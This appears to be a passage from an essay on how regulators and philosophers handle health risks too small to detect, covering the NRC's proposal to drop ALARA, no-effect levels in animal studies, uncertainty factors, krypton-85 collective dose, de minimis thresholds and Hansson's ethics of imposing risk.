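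The proposal would keep the general dose limits but would no longer require operators to keep reducing doses below them. Pappas (2026) reports in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* that the limit for the public, including people who live near a plant, is 100 millirem (1 mSv) a year. Under the proposal, operators would not have to try to reduce a dose that is already below 25 millirem, whereas the current objective for radioactive waste water is 3 millirem.

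The Commission calculates that 100 millirem every year would raise a person's lifetime risk of dying of cancer from 20% to 20.35%. If the added risk is proportional to the dose, 25 millirem a year adds about 9 in 10,000, and 3 millirem adds about 1 in 10,000. The objective for waste water thus happens to match the most lenient limit of concern that Hansson could find, and the new action level is about eight times as high. Even 100 millirem a year raises the risk by less than 2% in relative terms, so nobody is likely to detect the difference between these policies in the neighbours' health.

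Pappas quotes Emily Caffrey, a health physicist, who thinks the change is fair because in practice "people just drove doses as low as possible" and forgot the word "reasonably". The Health Physics Society supports ALARA as a practice but wants it kept out of regulation because it is subjective. Amir Bahadori, a nuclear engineer, doubts that doses will stay low without pressure from the regulator. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the Energy Department, which has its own reactors and rules, dropped the principle in January 2026 without a direct replacement. The *Position Statement on Ionising Radiation* (2025) from SRP, Britain's radiation protection society, reaffirmed the society's support for the international principles, including use of the linear model.

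The American proposal counts harm that studies cannot detect. *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang 2026) reports that the proposal gives $5,200 per person-rem (one rem received by one person) as an example of a reasonable limit on spending. At a 5% risk of death per sievert, a person-rem causes 0.0005 deaths, so the limit amounts to about $10 million per death prevented. A regulator could not set such a limit if it followed the Society's recommendation not to estimate risks at low doses. In late July, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (McDermott 2026) reported that the Commission expected to finish the rule in the "coming months".

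### When animals show no effect

Most chemicals have no study like INWORKS, so regulators have to start from animal experiments. Toxicologists give groups of animals different doses and look for the highest dose at which they see no harmful effect compared with untreated animals. They call this the no-observed-adverse-effect level, a name that readers can easily take to mean that the dose is harmless.

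Suppose that none of 50 animals given a certain dose develops a tumour. If the true risk is r, the chance of this result is (1 − r)⁵⁰, which falls to 5% when r is 5.8%. A dose that gives tumours to almost 6% of animals can therefore be classed as having no observed effect. To exclude a risk above 1 in 10,000 by the same standard, toxicologists would need about 30,000 animals without a single tumour.

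Manufacturers can also benefit from poor experiments when results are reported as a "no effect level". If none of ten animals develops a tumour, the result is compatible with a risk of up to 26%, so a manufacturer who tests fewer animals will tend to find "no effect" at higher doses. In *Replacing the No Effect Level (NOEL) with Bounded Effect Levels* (2002), Hansson proposed reporting how large the effect could still be. The toxicologists in the example would then say that the dose causes tumours in at most about 6% of animals, and a smaller experiment would have to report a higher bound.

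### Dividing by a thousand

Hansson relies on both knowledge of mechanisms and uncertainty factors to bridge the ethical gap. He says that if studies can detect a risk of 1 in 100 and we accept a risk of 1 in 100,000, the uncertainty factor must be 1,000.

This assumes that risk is proportional to dose, so that a thousandth of the dose carries a thousandth of the risk. If a dose carries an added risk of exactly 1 in 100, a thousandth of it could carry very different risks, depending on the shape of the dose-response curve.

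| How risk depends on dose | Added risk at a thousandth of the dose |
|---|---|
| Threshold above the reduced dose | None |
| Proportional to the square of the dose | 1 in 100 million |
| Proportional to the dose | 1 in 100,000 |
| Proportional to the square root of the dose | 3 in 10,000 |

The factor is large enough as long as the true curve lies on or below the straight line. It fails in the last case, where risk rises fastest at the lowest doses. This could happen if a tiny dose made a small group of very sensitive people ill, while everyone else could tolerate much more. Regulators therefore need some knowledge of mechanisms to know whether 1,000 is enough, so Hansson's two methods are not independent. He recommends combining them, because precaution without science "means acting with the wrong priorities".

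A factor of 1,000 is also larger than regulators commonly use. The traditional factor is 100, which combines a factor of ten for differences between animals and people with another ten for differences among people. Neither accounts for harm that the animal experiment was too small to detect. Assuming that risk is proportional to dose, if the true risk in the 50 animals was nearly 6%, the dose would have to be divided by almost 6,000 to reduce the risk to 1 in 100,000, before any allowance for the difference between species.

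The method does not work for radiation. On the linear model, a risk of 1 in 100 corresponds to 200 mSv. A thousandth of this is 0.2 mSv over a lifetime, which Americans receive from natural sources in less than a month. A limit at that level would rule out many useful activities to avoid a dose much smaller than the difference in background radiation between towns. This is a reason to weigh the added risk against the burden of avoiding it, which was the purpose of ALARA, but it does not make the risk acceptable.

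### How much proof is enough

Such decisions often have to rest on evidence that would not satisfy a scientist. Science places the burden of proof on whoever claims that a phenomenon exists, and Hansson thinks it should, because scientists need to be able to build on accepted results. But a body that protects health has a different purpose, so it may be right to restrict a chemical on relevant but inconclusive evidence of danger, before scientists accept that it is dangerous.

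Hansson illustrates the general point with a revolver. Someone looking for mislaid ammunition opens a revolver, checks it carefully and concludes that it is empty. He may well say that he knows it is unloaded. If somebody then points it at his head and asks to pull the trigger, he can reasonably refuse on the same evidence, because a mistake could now kill him.

Critics object that this permits expensive action on weak evidence, and some call it unscientific. Hansson replies that a decision rule can be unscientific either because it contradicts science, as creationism does, or because it does not follow from science. Precaution is unscientific only in the second sense, and so is the rule that we should wait for full proof. He also insists that the cautious regulator must use the same evidence as everyone else and give each piece the same relative weight. Only the total amount of evidence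 required for action is lower.

That answers the charge of being unscientific, but not the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's argument that reducing very small doses may do more harm to society than the radiation would, by hindering nuclear energy. If fossil fuels replace it, some people will die of air pollution, and most of those deaths will be undetectable too. To be cautious, a regulator who accepts weak evidence of harm from radiation must also accept weak evidence of harm from avoiding it.

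It also helps to scale the response to the strength of the evidence, so that acting on uncertain evidence doesn't mean treating it as certain. If there is an even chance that the linear model is right at low doses, and those doses have no effect if it is wrong, the Commission's value of $5,200 per person-rem falls to $2,600.

Hansson also points out that toxicologists draw on biochemistry and other sciences that have applied the ordinary standard of proof for generations. Regulators who want to avoid missing any possible danger should in principle also reconsider every metabolic pathway that biochemists left out of the textbooks for lack of proof. Hansson says no human scientist could revise all of science in this way, so only partial adjustments are possible. Regulators will therefore miss some dangers because of cautious decisions made long ago in another field.

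### What regulators accept for workers

Several regulators tolerate risks far above 1 in 10,000 for people who work with carcinogens. The European figures below are for the added risk of cancer from exposure over a 40-year working life.

| Regulator or adviser | Highest risk tolerated | Level to aim for |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 4 in 1,000 | 4 in 100,000 |
| Germany | 4 in 1,000 | 4 in 10,000, later 4 in 100,000 |
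| EU advisory committee (2022) | 4 in 1,000 | 4 in 100,000 |

Most of the ethical gap remains if we measure it from the risk levels to aim for, but it almost disappears if we measure it from the highest tolerated risk. That risk is 4 in 1,000, which is 40 times the most lenient limit of concern. The 1 in 100 that Hansson thinks studies can detect in a common disease is only two and a half times as high. However, regulators do not regard a tolerated risk as too small to need action. In Germany, employers must take steps to reduce their workers' risk if it falls between the tolerated level and the lower level to aim for.

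American agencies differ more widely. Pappas reports that the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, which advises on workplace hazards, recommends reducing exposures that cause more than one cancer per 10,000 workers. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which enforces the law, regards one death per 1,000 as a significant risk. Nuclear workers may legally receive 5 rem a year. Richardson told Pappas that, on the linear model, a career at that limit would add 20 percentage points to a worker's lifetime risk of cancer. About half of those cancers would be fatal. Very few workers come near such a dose, but if many did, studies would easily detect the additional cancers.

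Substance C, which causes five cancers per 1,000 workers, would be slightly above the European maximum. If risk is proportional to dose, an employer who cut the exposure by a fifth would reduce the risk to 4 in 1,000, but a study of his workers would still detect no increase in cancer. To know that he had complied, regulators would have to extrapolate from higher doses, as they usually do when they set these limits.

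## Small risks spread over very many people

Limits on workers' exposure cap the risk to each person, but when a technology reaches most of a population, a risk far below any such cap can still cause deaths. Hansson says that a risk factor that kills one person in a billion is not a high priority, and that it would arguably be no disaster if scientists could not discover risks that small. Sumner and Gilmour discuss a radioactive gas that poses a risk of almost exactly this size.

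### Six deaths at one in a billion

Reprocessing plants release the gas krypton-85 when they dissolve spent nuclear fuel. In 1992, British inspectors estimated that a year's releases at the authorised limit from the plant at Sellafield, in north-west England, would produce a collective dose (the sum of everyone's doses worldwide) of 123 sieverts. Shared among 4.5 billion people, this is 27 nanosieverts (billionths of a sievert) each, about as much as people get from natural sources in five minutes. At the usual 5% risk of death per sievert, each person's added risk is 1.4 in a billion, and the expected number of deaths is six.

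Substance C causes about as many cancers, but among only a thousand workers. Limiting each person's risk to one in a million would forbid C and allow the krypton. It would even allow 40 years of such releases, which would bring each person's added risk to 1 in 18 million and kill about 250 people. If regulators instead allowed any practice that they expected to kill less than one person, they would forbid the krypton but permit a workshop where ten people each ran a 1 in 20 risk of fatal cancer.

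The workshop shows why we need limits on each person's risk. Without them, a few people could bear a very heavy risk just because they are few. Someone whose own risk is one in a billion has hardly anything to complain about.

To show that this is not enough, Sumner and Gilmour imagine a gunman in London who has vowed to kill one person at random. Each Londoner's risk is one in several million, but clearly somebody should stop him. The comparison is unfair in that the gunman wants to kill and nobody at Sellafield does. But if a faulty valve were going to kill one random Londoner, the gas company would also have to repair it. Sumner and Gilmour quote Bo Lindell, a Swedish radiation protection expert, who thought we should also count the regret each person may feel at knowing somebody will be harmed.

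They also reject the argument that the deaths are few compared with other deaths, pointing out that any number looks small next to a large enough one. A British minister had made this argument by comparing about 25 deaths from weapons-test fallout with the country's 130,000 annual cancer deaths.

We can count the deaths and still decide that preventing them would cost too much. At $5,200 per person-rem, the value in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's proposal, avoiding one year's krypton dose would be worth up to $64 million. If removing the gas costs much more than that, Hansson is right that it should not be a high priority, but the reason is the cost as well as the size of the risk. Sumner and Gilmour distrust such reasoning. They quote a letter whose writer complained that another treatment plant at Sellafield had cost £500 million to prevent "two theoretical deaths per year" and thought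 the money could have gone to better causes. They reply that money saved this way is very unlikely to reach those causes.

### The warning about collective dose

*The 2007 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* advises against calculating cancer deaths from a collective dose made up of trivial individual doses. Harrison, Balonov and colleagues repeat this advice on the Commission's behalf in *Use of dose quantities in radiological protection* (2021), saying the uncertainties are so large that the results will be "more misleading than informative".

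The uncertainty affects the individual risk as much as the predicted number of deaths. If the true risk per sievert is half the usual estimate, the krypton causes three deaths instead of six, and each person's risk is 0.7 in a billion instead of 1.4. An official who calls the individual risk "vanishingly small" is relying on the same estimate as a critic who predicts six deaths. The straight line is also not necessarily less reliable for nanosieverts than for millisieverts. If radiation adds to damage that occurs anyway, only the slope is uncertain at such doses, and the slope matters just as much when 123,000 people receive the same collective dose at one millisievert each.

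The advice is sounder as a warning about how people read such numbers. "Six deaths" sounds like a count of actual deaths, when the true figure could be zero or a dozen. Adding up doses over centuries also requires guesses about future populations and medicine. Harrison and colleagues still recommend collective dose for comparing ways of protecting people, for example when planners must choose between larger doses to a few workers and smaller doses to many. Under ICRP's own principles, the number of people exposed should also be kept as low as reasonably achievable, which a limit on each person's dose does not do.

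In *Collective Dose Fallacy*, Thomas makes the more basic objection that a hundred aspirins will kill one person, but nobody dies if a hundred people take one each. Aspirin poisoning has a threshold, but whether radiation does too is in dispute, so the example cannot settle the question. *In defence of collective dose* (Fairlie and Sumner 2000) argues that the linear model supports adding up even very small doses, and objects to considering individual doses while ignoring the risk to society.

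### A thousand negligible risks

Limits of concern have a further weakness, which appears even if we care only about one person. Suppose that someone encounters 1,000 substances in the course of her life, and each gives her an independent 1 in 100,000 risk of death. Each risk is at one of the two most common limits. Her chance of dying from at least one of them is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00995,

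or about 1 in 100, the upper end of Hansson's ethical gap. A regulator who examined the substances one at a time would find nothing to act on.

Philosophers have asked whether any limit of this kind can be part of a correct theory of decision. Adler argues that it cannot be part of a theory for ideally rational decision-makers. If an option has a probability p of causing some harm, its expected value is

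p × (value if the harm occurs) + (1 − p) × (value if it does not).

As the probability of harm shrinks, the harm gets less weight, but the weight never suddenly drops to zero. Adler finds no better basis for a cut-off in theories that give special priority to health. He concedes that officials have limited time and may need shortcuts, but says nobody has a good method for telling justified shortcuts from unjustified ones.

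Stefánsson and Lundgren (2020) argue in *Against the De Minimis Principle* that a threshold will either lead us to ignore things as serious as a person's certain death or be unusable by ordinary people. In *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (2022), they describe the two options as applying the principle locally or globally. Suppose a machine is certain to kill its operator, but in one of two million equally likely ways. If we apply a threshold of one in a million locally, to each way separately, we ignore them all. If we apply it globally, adding the risks up first, we get the right answer, but we have had to consider all the tiny risks that the threshold was supposed to let us skip.

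Aven and Seif defend the principle as useful for handling risk in practice. That may be true where the risks are few and unrelated, but the principle is of little help to the woman with a thousand exposures.

Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* keeps a threshold but bases it on abnormality rather than probability. On his view, we may ignore an outcome if it would be abnormal enough, which roughly means that it would need a special explanation. This may not help those who want to dismiss the risk from the krypton. Someone winning a lottery needs no special explanation, however long the odds, and the same seems true of a cancer caused by a stray particle of radiation.

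### When nobody is unexposed

Harm from a universal exposure is also harder to discover. In 1985, the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose pointed out that if everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, studies comparing individuals would lead us to think that lung cancer was a genetic disease. Smoking would cause most of the cases, but patients would smoke no more than anyone else, so researchers would find only differences in susceptibility, much of which might be inherited.

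Smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer many times over, so the effect that goes undetected in Rose's example is enormous. When everyone is exposed, researchers have billions of people to study, rather than too few as with substance C, but no unexposed people to compare them with. They can use the method of the nuclear worker studies only if some people receive much more than others, but krypton-85 spreads through the whole atmosphere. They can compare disease rates before and after the exposure began, but diet, smoking and diagnosis change over the same years.

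If a technology reaches some regions before others, the later regions can serve as a comparison group for a time. A random order is best, since otherwise the richest regions will probably go first, and their health differs for many other reasons. Suppose the technology raises the lifetime risk of a common disease from 10.0% to 10.1%. With the same 5% error rates as before, researchers would need about two million people in each group, and more if the regions differ in other ways. A large country could manage that. For an added risk of 1 in 100,000, they would need nearly 20 billion people in each group, so a staged introduction cannot reveal such a risk.

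The length of the delay matters as much as the numbers. Suppose a cancer appears 20 years after exposure begins, and the second group of regions starts two years after the first. For two years, only the first group will show the excess. Researchers can learn something from this, but the second group will already have had 18 years of exposure when the excess first appears. To protect the second group, the delay would have to be longer than the disease takes to appear. Few governments would hold back a useful technology for 20 years without strong grounds for suspicion, so for slow diseases they will have to rely mainly on knowledge of mechanisms. For harms that appear within months, a short delay may be enough.

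### Harm by many contributors

Many small sources can also produce a large harm between them, with no source making a noticeable difference. Spiekermann shows that four plausible claims about such cases cannot all be true:

1. Only the effects of an act itself, with everyone else's acts held fixed, can make it wrong.
2. Those effects must include harm that somebody experiences, or at least a risk of it.
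3. Sometimes no single contribution changes what anyone experiences, although all the contributions together do.
4. Every contribution is wrong.

Spiekermann cites Hansson's 1999 paper for one possible solution, which is to give up the second claim and use theory to identify effects that nobody can feel. He is sympathetic, but thinks its supporters must explain what makes an act wrong if nobody experiences its consequences. The solution also seems to condemn a torturer who presses his button after 999 others have irrevocably pressed theirs, though Spiekermann thinks this last press makes no difference.

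He prefers to revise the first claim. Suppose a victim always notices two additional presses but never one. Each press then belongs to pairs that the victim can feel. Pressing is wrong if it is uncertain whether the other press in such a pair will happen. If all the other presses are already fixed, one more is permissible.

Hansson's solution is easier to defend in the krypton case, because the people who get cancer experience it. On the linear model, each release adds to the expected number of cancers, whatever other plants do. The operator of the last plant to release its gas therefore cannot use the last torturer's excuse, because that gas is still expected to cause six deaths.

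Even a very small share of the responsibility can be quantified. If a million households shared the benefit of Sellafield's releases equally, each would account for about six millionths of a death per year. British radiation experts estimated that a fatal radiation-induced cancer shortens its victim's life by about 15 years on average, so each household would account for the loss of about 50 minutes of somebody's life each year.

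If steps that are each harmless could together cause harm, people could perfectly follow a rule to do whatever has the best consequences and still bring about a disaster, because the rule would permit every step. But when each step carries its own expected harm, people following the rule would count that harm from the first step.

### Consent and the right not to be put at risk

Sumner and Gilmour stress that people can decide not to drive or work in a mine, but nobody can choose to avoid krypton-85. Hansson explains why there cannot be a general rule that whoever imposes a risk must get the consent of everyone exposed to it. You could veto my driving in your town, and I could veto your heating your house with coal, until "we can all block each other". He argues that asking what people would agree to in a fair hypothetical situation does not help either, because people with different attitudes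 to risk would want different rules, and nobody has shown that they could agree.

An absolute right not to be put at risk would also bring society to a halt. Hansson considers dropping the right for risks below some probability, but agrees with the philosopher Robert Nozick that a theory of rights gives no basis for such a threshold. Stealing a penny violates the owner's rights even though the loss is trivial. Hansson therefore keeps the right for every risk and asks what can override it. In his 2000 talk, he said that only the exposed person's own interest should override it, except in exceptional cases. In 2004, he worked towards a rule that would respect this limit and still let people live together.

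| When may we expose someone to a risk? | Hansson's difficulty with the rule |
|---|---|
| When a greater benefit to anyone outweighs it | One person may have to bear risks for another's gain |
| When a greater benefit to her outweighs it | It could stop all car traffic, since strangers' driving is of no use to her |
| Also when others face the same risk and she gains from the arrangement | Drivers can accept risks from one another, but people cannot exchange different kinds of risk |
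| When it is part of a social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage | A lower class could bear large risks at work for a marginal gain |
| When that system is also equitable | This is his preliminary answer, which he says needs further specification |

Only about one in 80 of the people who received the krypton dose lived in Britain. Under the first rule, Britain's gains might justify the release. Under the last rule, the British would have to show that a farmer in Bolivia gets a fair share of the benefits from a wider system in which people impose risks on one another. Hansson could therefore accept some releases without letting total benefits decide the matter. Sumner and Gilmour think that anyone who rejects utilitarianism must reject every release.

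If preventing a death is worth $10 million, a benefit of about 1.4 cents a year would outweigh the farmer's risk from the krypton alone. For a thousand risks of 1 in 100,000, he would need benefits worth about $100,000, and it becomes important whether he really receives them. Because Hansson's rule applies to the system, it still covers small risks that are imposed one at a time. But somebody then has to add up all the risks and benefits for each person, including the undetectable ones, which is the kind of work that limits of concern were meant to spare regulators.
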